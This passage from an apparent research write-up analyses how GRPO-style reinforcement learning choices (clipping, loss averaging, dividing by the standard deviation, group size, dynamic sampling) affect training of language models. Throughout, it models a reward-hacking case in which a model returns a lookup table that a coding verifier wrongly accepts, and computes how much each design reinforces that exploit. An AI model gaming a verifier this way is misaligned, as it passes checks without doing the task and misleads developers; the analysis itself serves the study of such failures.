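After the first update in each round of sampling, the clipping limit restricts rare tokens most. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it because its limit would be 1.08. DAPO makes 16 updates per round and raises the upper clipping setting from 0.2 to 0.28 so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise further.

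*MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that clipping removed rare words such as "However" and "Wait" after the first update, so they contributed nothing to later updates. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar shift in a 7-billion-parameter model. Low-probability tokens produced the largest gradients while the model was still close to the one that generated the rollouts, but clipping removed most of their contribution once the model had moved further away.

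The distinctive tokens of a rare exploit would probably follow the same pattern. They would count in full if the exploit's rollout is in the first update, but perhaps not at all if it is in a later one and the preceding updates have already made those tokens more likely. In that case, clipping slows the exploit's growth only within one round of sampling, because every ratio is back at 1 when the next round starts.

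### Averaging the loss over tokens or responses

The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. This gives each response equal weight, so each token counts for more in a short response than in a long one. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors shorter correct answers. It also favors longer wrong answers, because a long failure spreads its penalty over more tokens. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once.

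Suppose the lookup-table rollout has 200 tokens and each of the fifteen failures has 2,000. The exploit's advantage is 3.87 under both the original rule and DAPO's. The original rule gives each of its tokens a weight of 3.87/(16 × 200), about 0.0012. DAPO's rule gives each one 3.87/30,200, about 0.00013, so the short exploit loses almost nine tenths of its influence.

The identity holds under both rules if $s_i$ is defined to match. It is the average of a response's token gradients under the original rule and their sum under DAPO's rule, which also multiplies the whole update by the group size divided by the group's total number of tokens. Under DAPO's rule, a short exploit therefore has a small $s_i$ because it has few tokens to add up. An exploit that follows a long stretch of reasoning would gain nothing from the original rule.

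### What the optimizer cancels

Most trainers adjust the gradient before applying it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient in the run were twice as large, the first average and the square root would both double, so the update would stay the same. *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes this property for AdamW, the variant that DAPO uses. The property holds even when each weight's gradient is multiplied by a different constant.

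Switching off the division in the 16-problem batch lowers the total coefficient from 7.74 to 3.81. If the rest of the run changes in the same proportion, Adam makes up for this roughly twofold drop. The exploit problem's share also falls, from 3.1 to 1.5 percent, and Adam cannot restore it because Adam acts only after the gradients of all 16 problems have been added together.

The same reasoning applies to a calculation by Fatemi and colleagues, who find that dropping the division by the standard deviation shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Dropping it also halves the advantages in evenly split groups. Relative to those, a lone success's advantage shrinks by a factor of only about 1.5 at $G = 8$ and 4 at $G = 64$.

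The cancellation takes time when the scale changes during a run. *CreditFilter* (2026) calculates how Adam's step changes when a steady gradient quadruples after 100 updates. The step is 1.89 times what it would otherwise have been ten updates after the change, and 1.12 times 300 updates after it.

In a long stretch of training where most mixed groups have a single success, Adam would therefore gradually scale the small updates back up. It would not scale up the update from an isolated batch in which fifteen groups contribute no gradient and the exploit supplies all of it. The total coefficient in that batch is about a thirty-second of the total in the mostly even batch, and Adam's running averages still reflect the earlier, larger gradients.

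Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such memory, so the overall scale doesn't cancel out and matters as much as the shares. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD matches or outperforms AdamW in reinforcement learning for language models. With SGD, switching off the division would roughly halve the step on the 16-problem batch unless the trainer raised the learning rate to compensate.

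## Theory: dividing by the standard deviation favours the hardest and easiest problems

Dr. GRPO drops the division by each problem's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues argue that this division gives extra weight to problems the model almost never or almost always solves, so training no longer maximizes the average success rate. Their argument is mathematically correct, but whether the extra weight does any harm depends on how the problems interact and on whether the rare successes are real.

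### The difficulty objection and the length objection

Liu and colleagues also object to GRPO's division by response length, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, but a trainer can remove either one alone. DAPO, for example, changes the averaging over tokens but keeps the division by the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither a standard deviation nor a length belongs in the update, because neither appears when one derives the policy gradient from the expected reward.

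Liu and colleagues accept that rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but point out that trainers usually compute the standard deviation over the whole batch. Every advantage is then divided by the same number, which changes the size of the step but not the relative weight of the problems. Dividing each group's advantages by that group's own standard deviation does change the weights, an effect they call a "question-level difficulty bias".

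### The objective that GRPO climbs

For a problem with success rate $p$, the expected reward is $p$, so the plain policy gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta p$ over the training problems. Subtracting the group mean only multiplies this by $(G-1)/G$. Dr. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average success rate.

In a very large group, the standard deviation of the rewards settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and GRPO's average update is

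$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of some function $F(p)$ whose derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ has that derivative:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = 2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO with large groups therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*) and Davis and Recht (*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*) derived this result independently in October 2025. Both derivations leave out clipping, so they describe training that makes one update per batch of rollouts.

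The derivative is the weight GRPO gives to a small gain in $p$. It is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent, 3.3 at 10 percent, 4.6 at 5 percent and 10 at 1 percent. The weight is symmetric around 50 percent, so it is also 4.6 at 95 percent. Under Dr. GRPO, the weight is 1 at every success rate.

An update can raise one of the two objectives while lowering the other. Suppose it raises the success rate on one problem from 1 to 5 percent and lowers it on another from 50 to 42 percent. The average success rate over the two problems falls by 2 percentage points. On the arcsine scale, the first problem gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.16, so GRPO's objective rises.

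Statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to even out sampling noise. The fraction of successes varies between groups 2.3 times as much at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.05$. If the groups are large enough, the transform makes this variation nearly the same at every success rate. GRPO's objective thus measures progress roughly in units of sampling noise. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this makes training more stable.

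Other divisors lead to other objectives by the same argument. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance gives approximately the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dai and colleagues divide by the mean absolute deviation, which is twice the variance for 0/1 rewards, so their objective is half the log-odds. Heckel and colleagues divide by the success rate, which gives $\log p$, the same objective as fine-tuning the model only on its own correct answers.

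| The trainer divides by | Objective in large groups | Weight at 5%, relative to 50% | Weight at 95%, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Success rate | $\log p$ | 10 | 0.5 |

All four objectives increase with $p$, so a model that could reach 100 percent on every problem would maximise all of them. With a single training problem, they would rank all models identically. The choice of objective matters only when progress on one problem reduces progress on another, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht compare this choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task. They see no reason to prefer any of the rescalings to plain $p$.

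### The weight in groups of 8 or 16

The formula $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but no real group can produce such a weight. Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for a finite group. Take one rollout, and let $s$ be the number of successes among the other $G-1$. The rollout gets some advantage $b_s$ if it succeeds and $a_s$ if it fails. The weight on a small gain in $p$ is the average difference between them:

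$$w_G(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

When $p$ is close to zero, the other rollouts almost always all fail. If the remaining rollout succeeds, it has the lone-success advantage, $b_0 = \sqrt{G-1}$. If it fails too, every advantage in the group is zero, so $a_0 = 0$. The weight therefore approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which means that GRPO's objective weights the first small increase in $p$ from zero by the advantage of a lone success.

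| Success rate | Weight, G = 8 | Weight, G = 16 | Weight, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 2.65 | 3.87 | No limit |
| 1% | 2.61 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.59 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2.00 |

In groups of 8, a small gain from a 5 percent success rate counts 1.3 times as much as one from a 50 percent rate. In groups of 16, it counts 1.7 times as much, and in the large-group formula, 2.3 times. At the group sizes developers normally use, the difficulty weighting is much milder than under the arcsine objective, and it is nearly the same at success rates of 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

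The weight applies to a gain of fixed size in $p$. Such gains are harder to achieve near 0 and 100 percent, so the evenly split problem still gets the largest update. In large groups with gradient differences of equal length, a problem with a 5 percent success rate gets 44 percent of the evenly split problem's update under GRPO and 19 percent under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues object to this difference, and Bay and Yearick found a shift in the same direction on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems.

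### Success amplification

Seven months before the arcsine derivations, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, expressed GRPO's advantages in terms of the success rate and considered their effect over many rounds of training. He considers the large advantage of a rare success useful because a model that rarely succeeds should reinforce the successes it has.

His analysis idealizes the training. In each round, the trainer finds the best possible policy for GRPO's objective, with no clipping and with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model. If the reference model's success rate on a problem is $p_{\text{ref}}$, the success rate after round $n$ satisfies

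$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}.$$

This form leaves out the small constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is GRPO's weight divided by $\beta$. It is always positive, so the success rate is higher than the reference model's in every round and at any value where it settles. Mroueh calls this success amplification. A problem with a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero.

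With $\beta = 5$, a problem that starts at a 5 percent success rate goes to 11.6, 8.9 and 9.6 percent in the first three rounds and settles near 9.4. A problem that starts at 50 percent settles near 60. Without the division by the standard deviation, the last term would be $1/\beta$. With $\beta$ halved to 2.5, the 50 percent problem would still reach about 60 percent, but the 5 percent problem would reach only 7.3 percent instead of 9.4, so the division amplifies rare success more.

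Mroueh also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of 16 and $\beta = 0.1$. Its average success rate on the test problems rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. As the theory predicts, its success rate hardly changed on problems it never solved at the start. However, with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula also predicts that the success rate on a problem will rise from 5 percent to almost 100 percent in a single round. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and improves much less than that.

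### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from MATH. With both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward leveled off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers. Liu and colleagues describe its reasoning performance as maintained rather than improved.

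Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the difficulty weighting. The length correction is expected to shorten wrong answers. If the difficulty weighting had done much harm, removing it should also have raised accuracy. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, also changed both divisions.

The paper's best-known result is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition. Liu and colleagues trained it with Dr. GRPO and compared it with other developers' models, which differ in much more than the advantage formula. Testing the objection about problem difficulty requires training runs that differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation. Other researchers have since run these experiments.

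### The division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* defends the division on different grounds. Gradient ascent follows the slope at the current point, so a long step can overshoot where the curvature is high, meaning the slope changes quickly. The paper proves that, in a simplified model, the curvature of a problem's success rate $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. Curvature is therefore low when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent, so longer steps are safe on those problems, and dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ lengthens their steps the most.

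The square root comes from the length of the step. A longer step can take the model to a point where the curvature is higher than at the start. Over the region that a GRPO step can reach, the paper's bound on the curvature is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

The paper also compares guarantees on how quickly training converges. GRPO's guarantee is better than that of the same update without the division when the standard deviation, averaged over problems and training steps, is below 0.4. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a problem solved half the time and 0.4 for one solved 20 or 80 percent of the time, so any dataset with many nearly solved or nearly hopeless problems should fall below the threshold. The averages measured in the training runs were well below it. These guarantees are worst-case limits, so a better guarantee does not ensure faster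 training.

The proof also assumes that a step on one problem has no effect on any other. Extra weight on the hardest problems then can't harm performance on the others, so the proof leaves out the trade-offs that make Liu and colleagues' objection matter. In the experiments, gradients from different problems were nearly orthogonal only early on and became increasingly coupled as training continued.

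For problems that do interact, the paper proves a guarantee for a modified algorithm called IS-GRPO, which samples problems in proportion to their standard deviation and then divides each update by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average. This removes the difficulty weighting, so the expected update points toward a higher average success rate, as Dr. GRPO's does.

The experiments support dividing by the standard deviation more strongly than the proofs do. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with groups of 8 and changed only the divisor. The final accuracies, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

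| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each problem's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of difficulty weighting, because both methods rescale the advantages but only the first changes the balance between problems. The per-problem divisor scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher. Results varied between runs by about half a point on the easier problems and about one point elsewhere, so the 1.8-point gap on the harder GSM8K problems is the least certain. In this setting, GRPO reached a higher average accuracy than the methods that directly optimize it.

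The methods were indistinguishable for the first 100 steps. A gap opened between steps 100 and 300, when success rates had come to differ more from problem to problem. On the harder problems, the lead over the undivided update reached about 7 points before narrowing.

A 7-billion-parameter model gave mixed results. On a training set where it could already solve 68 percent of the problems, the three methods finished between 85.4 and 86.1 percent, a difference within the noise. IS-GRPO reached 87.1 percent, probably because it stopped sampling problems the model had already solved. On harder training problems, the per-problem divisor finished about 2 points ahead of the batch-wide one and 6 points ahead of no division on a small competition benchmark, but each method was run only once.

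The original 2025 version of the paper concluded that the division "consistently improves stability and convergence". The later revision limits this claim to training in which the problems with mixed results differ enough in difficulty. It also notes that in groups of 8 the division can change the relative weight of two such problems by a factor of at most 1.5, which limits how much it can help or harm.

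### When hard problems deserve extra weight

The difficulty objection assumes that the average success rate is the right goal, but a developer may reasonably want something else. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the successful attempt may contain a method the model rarely uses and could learn to use more often. A success on a problem it solves half the time probably teaches it less.

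Some goals require far more weight on hard problems than GRPO gives. Suppose users run the model eight times on each problem and keep any solution that works. If the model's success rate on a single attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^8$, and its derivative is $8(1-p)^7$. A small increase in $p$ therefore raises that chance by about 5.6 times the increase when $p$ is 5 percent, but by only 0.06 times the increase when $p$ is 50 percent. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that training methods built for this goal shift the learning signal strongly toward hard problems.

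This reasoning supports GRPO's extra weight on hard problems but not on easy ones, since a gain at 95 percent success contributes almost nothing to the eight-attempt goal. Multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1-p$ would keep most of the extra weight on hard problems, with a weight of 4.4 at 5 percent success, and reduce the weight at 95 percent to 0.23. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got much the same effect by sampling each problem in proportion to its failure rate. Anyone defending the extra weight on easy problems would have to appeal to reliability, because going from 98 to 99 percent success halves the number of failures.

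### When the rare success is an exploit

All of these formulas count anything the verifier rewards as a success, so on a coding problem the model cannot solve, $p$ is the rate at which it produces the lookup table. With large groups, raising that rate from 0 to 5 percent gains 14 percent of the most the problem can contribute to GRPO's objective, compared with 5 percent under Dr. GRPO. The extra weight GRPO gives to rare successes therefore also reinforces the exploit when it is rare.

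Rare successes are the ones most likely to be exploits. Suppose the model tries the lookup table in 1 percent of its attempts on every problem, and the verifier always accepts it. Exploits then make up 2 percent of the rewarded rollouts on a problem that the model solves legitimately in 50 percent of attempts, but 91 percent on one that it solves legitimately in 0.1 percent. In groups of 16, GRPO's weight is about 1.9 on the first problem and 3.7 on the second, so the division nearly doubles the relative weight of the problem where rewards are less reliable. The actual numbers depend on how exploits are distributed, but legitimate successes become rarer as problems get harder, while an exploit that works on any problem may not.

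Mroueh's idealized training multiplies the probability of every rewarded response to a problem by the same factor, whether the response is the lookup table or an honest solution. If the reference model produces the lookup table in 4 percent of attempts and an honest solution in 1 percent, training that raises the total success rate to 50 percent raises these rates to 40 and 10 percent. Success amplification therefore guarantees a higher reward but leaves the proportion of honest solutions among rewarded answers unchanged.

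Dropping the division by the standard deviation reduces the relative weight of rare exploits but does not remove the incentive to use them. Dr. GRPO's objective, like the arcsine one, is highest when every response earns the reward, and a model can reach that maximum either by always returning the lookup table or by always solving the problem.

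## Probability: group size and the chance of sampling a rare exploit

An exploit can affect training only if the model samples it. Let $p$ be the exploit rate on a coding problem the model cannot otherwise solve, so the verifier rewards only the lookup table. Sampling more rollouts makes the lookup table more likely to appear, but splitting the same rollouts into larger groups does not. Larger groups still strengthen the average push toward the lookup table, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

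### The chance within one group

One rollout misses the exploit with probability $1-p$. The trainer draws the rollouts of a group independently, so all $G$ of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^G$, and

$$P(\text{at least one exploit}) = 1-(1-p)^G.$$

For exactly one exploit, any of the $G$ rollouts can be the one that has it, and the other $G-1$ must miss:

$$P(\text{exactly one exploit}) = G\,p\,(1-p)^{G-1}.$$

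With an exploit rate of 1 percent, the chances are as follows.

| Group size G | At least one exploit | Exactly one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 13.8% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 23.4% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 34.0% |

While $Gp$ is small, the chance of at least one exploit and the chance of exactly one are both close to $Gp$, so doubling the group size nearly doubles them. A rare exploit is then almost always the only success in its group, and it gets the largest advantage its group size allows. When $p$ is 1 percent, among groups that contain an exploit, about 97 percent of those with 8 rollouts contain exactly one, compared with 72 percent of those with 64. The chance of exactly one exploit peaks at about 37 percent when $G$ is near $1/p$, or 100 rollouts. In groups without an exploit, every advantage is zero.

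### More rollouts, or the same rollouts regrouped

Suppose the exploit works on every problem and the model produces it in 0.1 percent of rollouts. The probability that a training step with 256 rollouts includes the exploit at least once is then $1-0.999^{256}$, or about 23 percent. This probability depends on the total number of rollouts, not the group size, so it is the same for 32 problems with 8 rollouts each, 16 problems with 16, or 4 problems with 64. With 1,024 rollouts it rises to 64 percent, whether the trainer adds problems or enlarges the groups.

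If the exploit works only on some problems, larger groups make it slightly less likely to appear in a given step, because the batch covers fewer problems. Suppose it works on a tenth of the problems and appears in 1 percent of the rollouts on those. With 256 rollouts per step, it appears in 22 percent of steps when the groups have 8 rollouts and in 18 percent when they have 64. The average number of exploits per step is the same, since the larger groups more often contain several.

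Even a very rare exploit can be likely to appear at least once over a whole run. If each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exploit, whatever the problem, 1,000 steps of 256 rollouts have a 23 percent chance of including it. With 8,192 rollouts a step, the chance is above 99.9 percent.

Recent training runs keep to the usual groups of 8 or 16, but the number of problems per step varies widely. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained Qwen models on mathematics, and *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) both used 256 problems a step with 8 rollouts each. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trained a safety classifier, used 128 problems with 16 rollouts each, and *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 128 with 8. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which trained an open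 model for mathematics and search, tried both 24 problems with 16 rollouts and 384 with 8. *DAPO* (2025) used 512 with 16. The last column below gives the chance that one batch of each size includes an exploit that works on every problem and appears in 1 in 10,000 rollouts on average.

| Problems × group size | Rollouts in the batch | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 16 | 384 | 4% |
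| 128 × 8 | 1,024 | 10% |
| 256 × 8 or 128 × 16 | 2,048 | 19% |
| 384 × 8 | 3,072 | 26% |
| 512 × 16 | 8,192 | 56% |

Developers may use larger groups as their training budgets grow. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048 and found that the best size rises with the total rollout budget, then levels off. When they trained on hard problems, which a 7-billion-parameter model had solved at most once in 16 attempts, large groups were essential for discovering rare successes. The same sampling formula applies to rare exploits, so a developer who uses larger groups also becomes more likely to sample an exploit on any given problem.

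In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested regrouping directly by training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 problems and groups of 8, then with 64 problems and groups of 16. Accuracy rose at about the same rate per rollout in both runs, and a second pair with twice as many rollouts gave the same result. However, they had removed problems that the model never or always solved, and they preferentially sampled problems with success rates near 50 percent, so rare successes could hardly have affected the outcome.

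A trainer can also move rollouts from one problem to another. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* gives an example in which an easier question gets 4 rollouts and a harder one gets 12, instead of 8 each. If the harder question has an exploit rate of 1 percent, the chance of sampling the exploit there rises from 7.7 to 11.4 percent, and the advantage of a lone success rises from 2.65 to 3.32. If the exploit works equally well on both questions, the chance of sampling it at least once across the two does not change, but more of the exploits occur on the harder question, where no honest solution earns reward alongside them.

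### The expected pull toward the exploit

How strongly a problem pushes the model toward its exploit, on average, depends on both the chance of sampling the exploit and the size of the update when that happens. For a lone success, the coefficient of the update is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ with the division by the standard deviation and $(G-1)/G^2$ without it. While $G$ is well below $1/p$, a group contains one exploit with probability of about $Gp$ and almost never more than one. The expected pull is therefore about

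$$Gp \cdot \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1} \quad\text{with the division,}\qquad Gp\cdot\frac{G-1}{G^2} = p\,\frac{G-1}{G} \approx p \quad\text{without it.}$$

A larger group is more likely to contain the exploit, but averaging over the group reduces the exploit's influence by the same factor. If rewards are not divided by the group's standard deviation, these effects cancel and the expected pull toward the exploit is about $p$, the chance that a single attempt finds it. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the successful attempt's advantage grow with group size, so the expected pull grows too.

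This growth cannot continue forever. Once $G$ is much larger than $1/p$, nearly every group contains exploits, and they make up a fraction of about $p$. The coefficient then settles at $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is close to $\sqrt p$ for a rare exploit. For group sizes in between, Bay and Yearick give the exact average as a sum over the possible numbers of successes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}.$$

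Without the division, the exact average is $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$. The table shows both for an exploit rate of 1 percent. The last two columns show the ratio of the pull to that of a problem the model solves half the time, again assuming that the gradient differences have equal length.

| Group size G | Expected pull, GRPO | Expected pull, Dr. GRPO | Relative to a 50% problem, GRPO | Relative to a 50% problem, Dr. GRPO |
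|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.0087 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0.0093 | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| 64 | 0.067 | 0.0097 | 13.4% | 4.0% |
| Very large | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 19.9% | 4.0% |

Under GRPO, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 multiplies the pull by 2.6. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the pull rises by only an eighth, and it does not change relative to the pull of the 50 percent problem. The relative figures matter most with Adam, which gradually cancels changes in overall scale.

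The same growth occurs when the total number of rollouts is fixed. With 256 rollouts per step, a lone exploit contributes its advantage divided by 256 to the batch average. This contribution is three times as large with 4 groups of 64 as with 32 groups of 8, even though the exploit is no more likely to appear.

In the toy model with one log-odds parameter, each visit to the problem raises the log-odds on average by the expected pull times the learning rate. With groups of 8 and a learning rate of 0.2, an exploit rate of 1 percent takes about 100 visits to double, ignoring the randomness of sampling. Starting from 0.1 percent, doubling takes nearly 1,000 visits. Growth speeds up as the exploit becomes more common, because the model samples it more often. Real training is much less smooth, since at an exploit rate of 1 percent about 92 percent of groups contain no exploit and leave its probability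 unchanged.

### Why a small group caps the advantage

If GRPO used the true success rate $p$ instead of estimating it from the group, a success would get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is about 9.9 at a success rate of 1 percent and 1,000 at one in a million. With a group of 8, the advantage is at most 2.65, because the estimated success rate is at least 1/8 in any group that contains a success.

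Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, treat this gap as an error to correct. They consider only groups with both successes and failures. They prove that when a problem's true success rate is below 50 percent, successes in such groups get a smaller advantage on average than the true rate would give them, with or without division by the standard deviation. At a success rate of 1 percent and a group size of 8, a success gets an average advantage of 2.58 instead of 9.9 with the division, and 0.87 instead of 0.99 without it.

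GRPO still amplifies rare successes, but a small group limits the amplification, which is a partial safeguard when the success is an exploit. An advantage of 2.65 is large compared with the 1.00 that a success gets in an evenly split group, or the 0.875 that a lone success gets without dividing by the standard deviation. But it is small compared with the 9.9 that the success would get if the advantage were computed from the true success rate.

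Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased when silent groups are included. At a success rate of 1 percent, about 92 percent of groups of 8 have a mean of zero. The means of the rest average 12.9 percent, which makes the overall average exactly 1 percent. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update still follows the true gradient of the success rate, so underestimated advantages in the mixed groups do not by themselves show that hard problems get too little weight.

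A lone success is also weak evidence that a problem is very hard. Yang and colleagues took 100 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved once in 8 attempts, 50 from the MATH dataset and 50 from DAPO's mathematics dataset, and sampled 128 attempts at each. If the success rate were 1/8, about 16 of the 128 would succeed. Only 24 of the MATH problems and 15 of the DAPO problems had fewer than 16 successes. So on most of the problems, the group of 8 had not overstated the success rate, and the lone success had not been undervalued.

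Yang and colleagues' remedy, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. On problems that look harder than this estimate would suggest, it increases the advantages of successes and shrinks the penalties for failures. With groups of 8, HA-DW raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 percent. Doubling the group size to 16 without HA-DW gave about 47.0 percent. HA-DW still led by 1.5 points when they held the total number of generated tokens equal.

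The correction depends only on rewards, so it would also increase an exploit's advantage. Suppose the running accuracy estimate is 50 percent and the lookup table is the only success among 8 rollouts. HA-DW multiplies its advantage by $\lambda e^{0.375}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that worked best at 1.3 to 1.5. With $\lambda = 1.3$, the advantage rises from 2.65 to about 5.0, still well below 9.9.

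### When a group misses the rarer kind of success

A problem often has several kinds of rewarded answer, and a group may contain only the common ones. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens in groups that produce an update. Let $p$ be the total success rate and $\tau$ the rate of the rare kind. The probability is

$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

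The first term is the chance that no rollout is of the rare kind. The other two subtract the chance that every rollout is a common success and the chance that every rollout fails, since neither kind of group gives a learning signal.

With $p$ at 50 percent and $\tau$ at 1 percent, the probability that a group has mixed rewards but misses the rare success is 49 percent for groups of 2, 92 percent for groups of 8 and 53 percent for groups of 64. Very small groups often give no learning signal because all their attempts earn the same reward, and very large ones usually include the rare success. At the usual sizes, most updates reinforce only the common answers.

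Missing a rare exploit is harmless, but it is more worrying when the exploit is common and the honest solution is rare. Suppose the model returns the lookup table in 20 percent of rollouts and solves the problem honestly in 1 percent. The chance that GRPO reinforces the lookup table in a group with no honest solution is 32 percent for groups of 2, 77 percent for 8, 83 percent for 16 and 53 percent for 64, so the conventional group sizes are close to the worst ones in this example.

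Plyusov and colleagues looked for this pattern by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO at five group sizes. They measured pass@1 (success on a single attempt) and pass@256 (at least one success in 256 attempts). A low pass@256 suggests that the model has lost some of its rarer solutions. The averages over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
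| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

Pass@256 was lowest at a group size of 8, as the formula suggests it might be. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model rarely produced. These became less likely at every group size, with the largest drop again at 8.

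The match in shape doesn't establish the cause. In a separate maze task, each problem had only one correct answer, so no group could reinforce one solution at another's expense, but GRPO training still made the model less likely to succeed when given many attempts. Plyusov and colleagues attribute that decline to changes across problems. They also say their formula cannot predict which group size will be worst for a real model.

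F-GRPO, a modification of GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, usually with $\gamma = 0.5$. This reduces the weight of problems that the model already solves often. It raised pass@256 on mathematics in all nine tested combinations of model and training method, by 3.9 points on average. But on the 7-billion-parameter model, lowering GRPO's learning rate to match the average reduction in advantages raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 69.2, compared with 70.3 for F-GRPO. Much of the benefit on that model may therefore come from taking smaller steps.

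The reweighting is slightly unhelpful against a rare exploit. In groups of 8 with $\gamma = 0.5$, a lone success keeps 94 percent of its advantage, while a success in an evenly split group keeps 71 percent. The problem where the exploit occurred therefore gains about a third in weight relative to the evenly split problem.

### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces silent groups with mixed ones, which raises the share of lone-success groups in the batch. Suppose a batch of 16 groups has 8 silent groups, 7 evenly split ones and 1 with a lone exploit. If the replacements have the same 7-to-1 ratio of evenly split to lone-exploit groups, the full batch has 14 evenly split groups and 2 with a lone exploit, so the share of lone-exploit groups doubles from 1/16 to 1/8.

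Assuming equal gradient differences and groups of 16, the exploits' share of the update stays at 6.5 percent, because the number of evenly split groups also doubles. Filling this batch takes twice as many rollouts, so an exploit appears twice as often per step but no more often per rollout.

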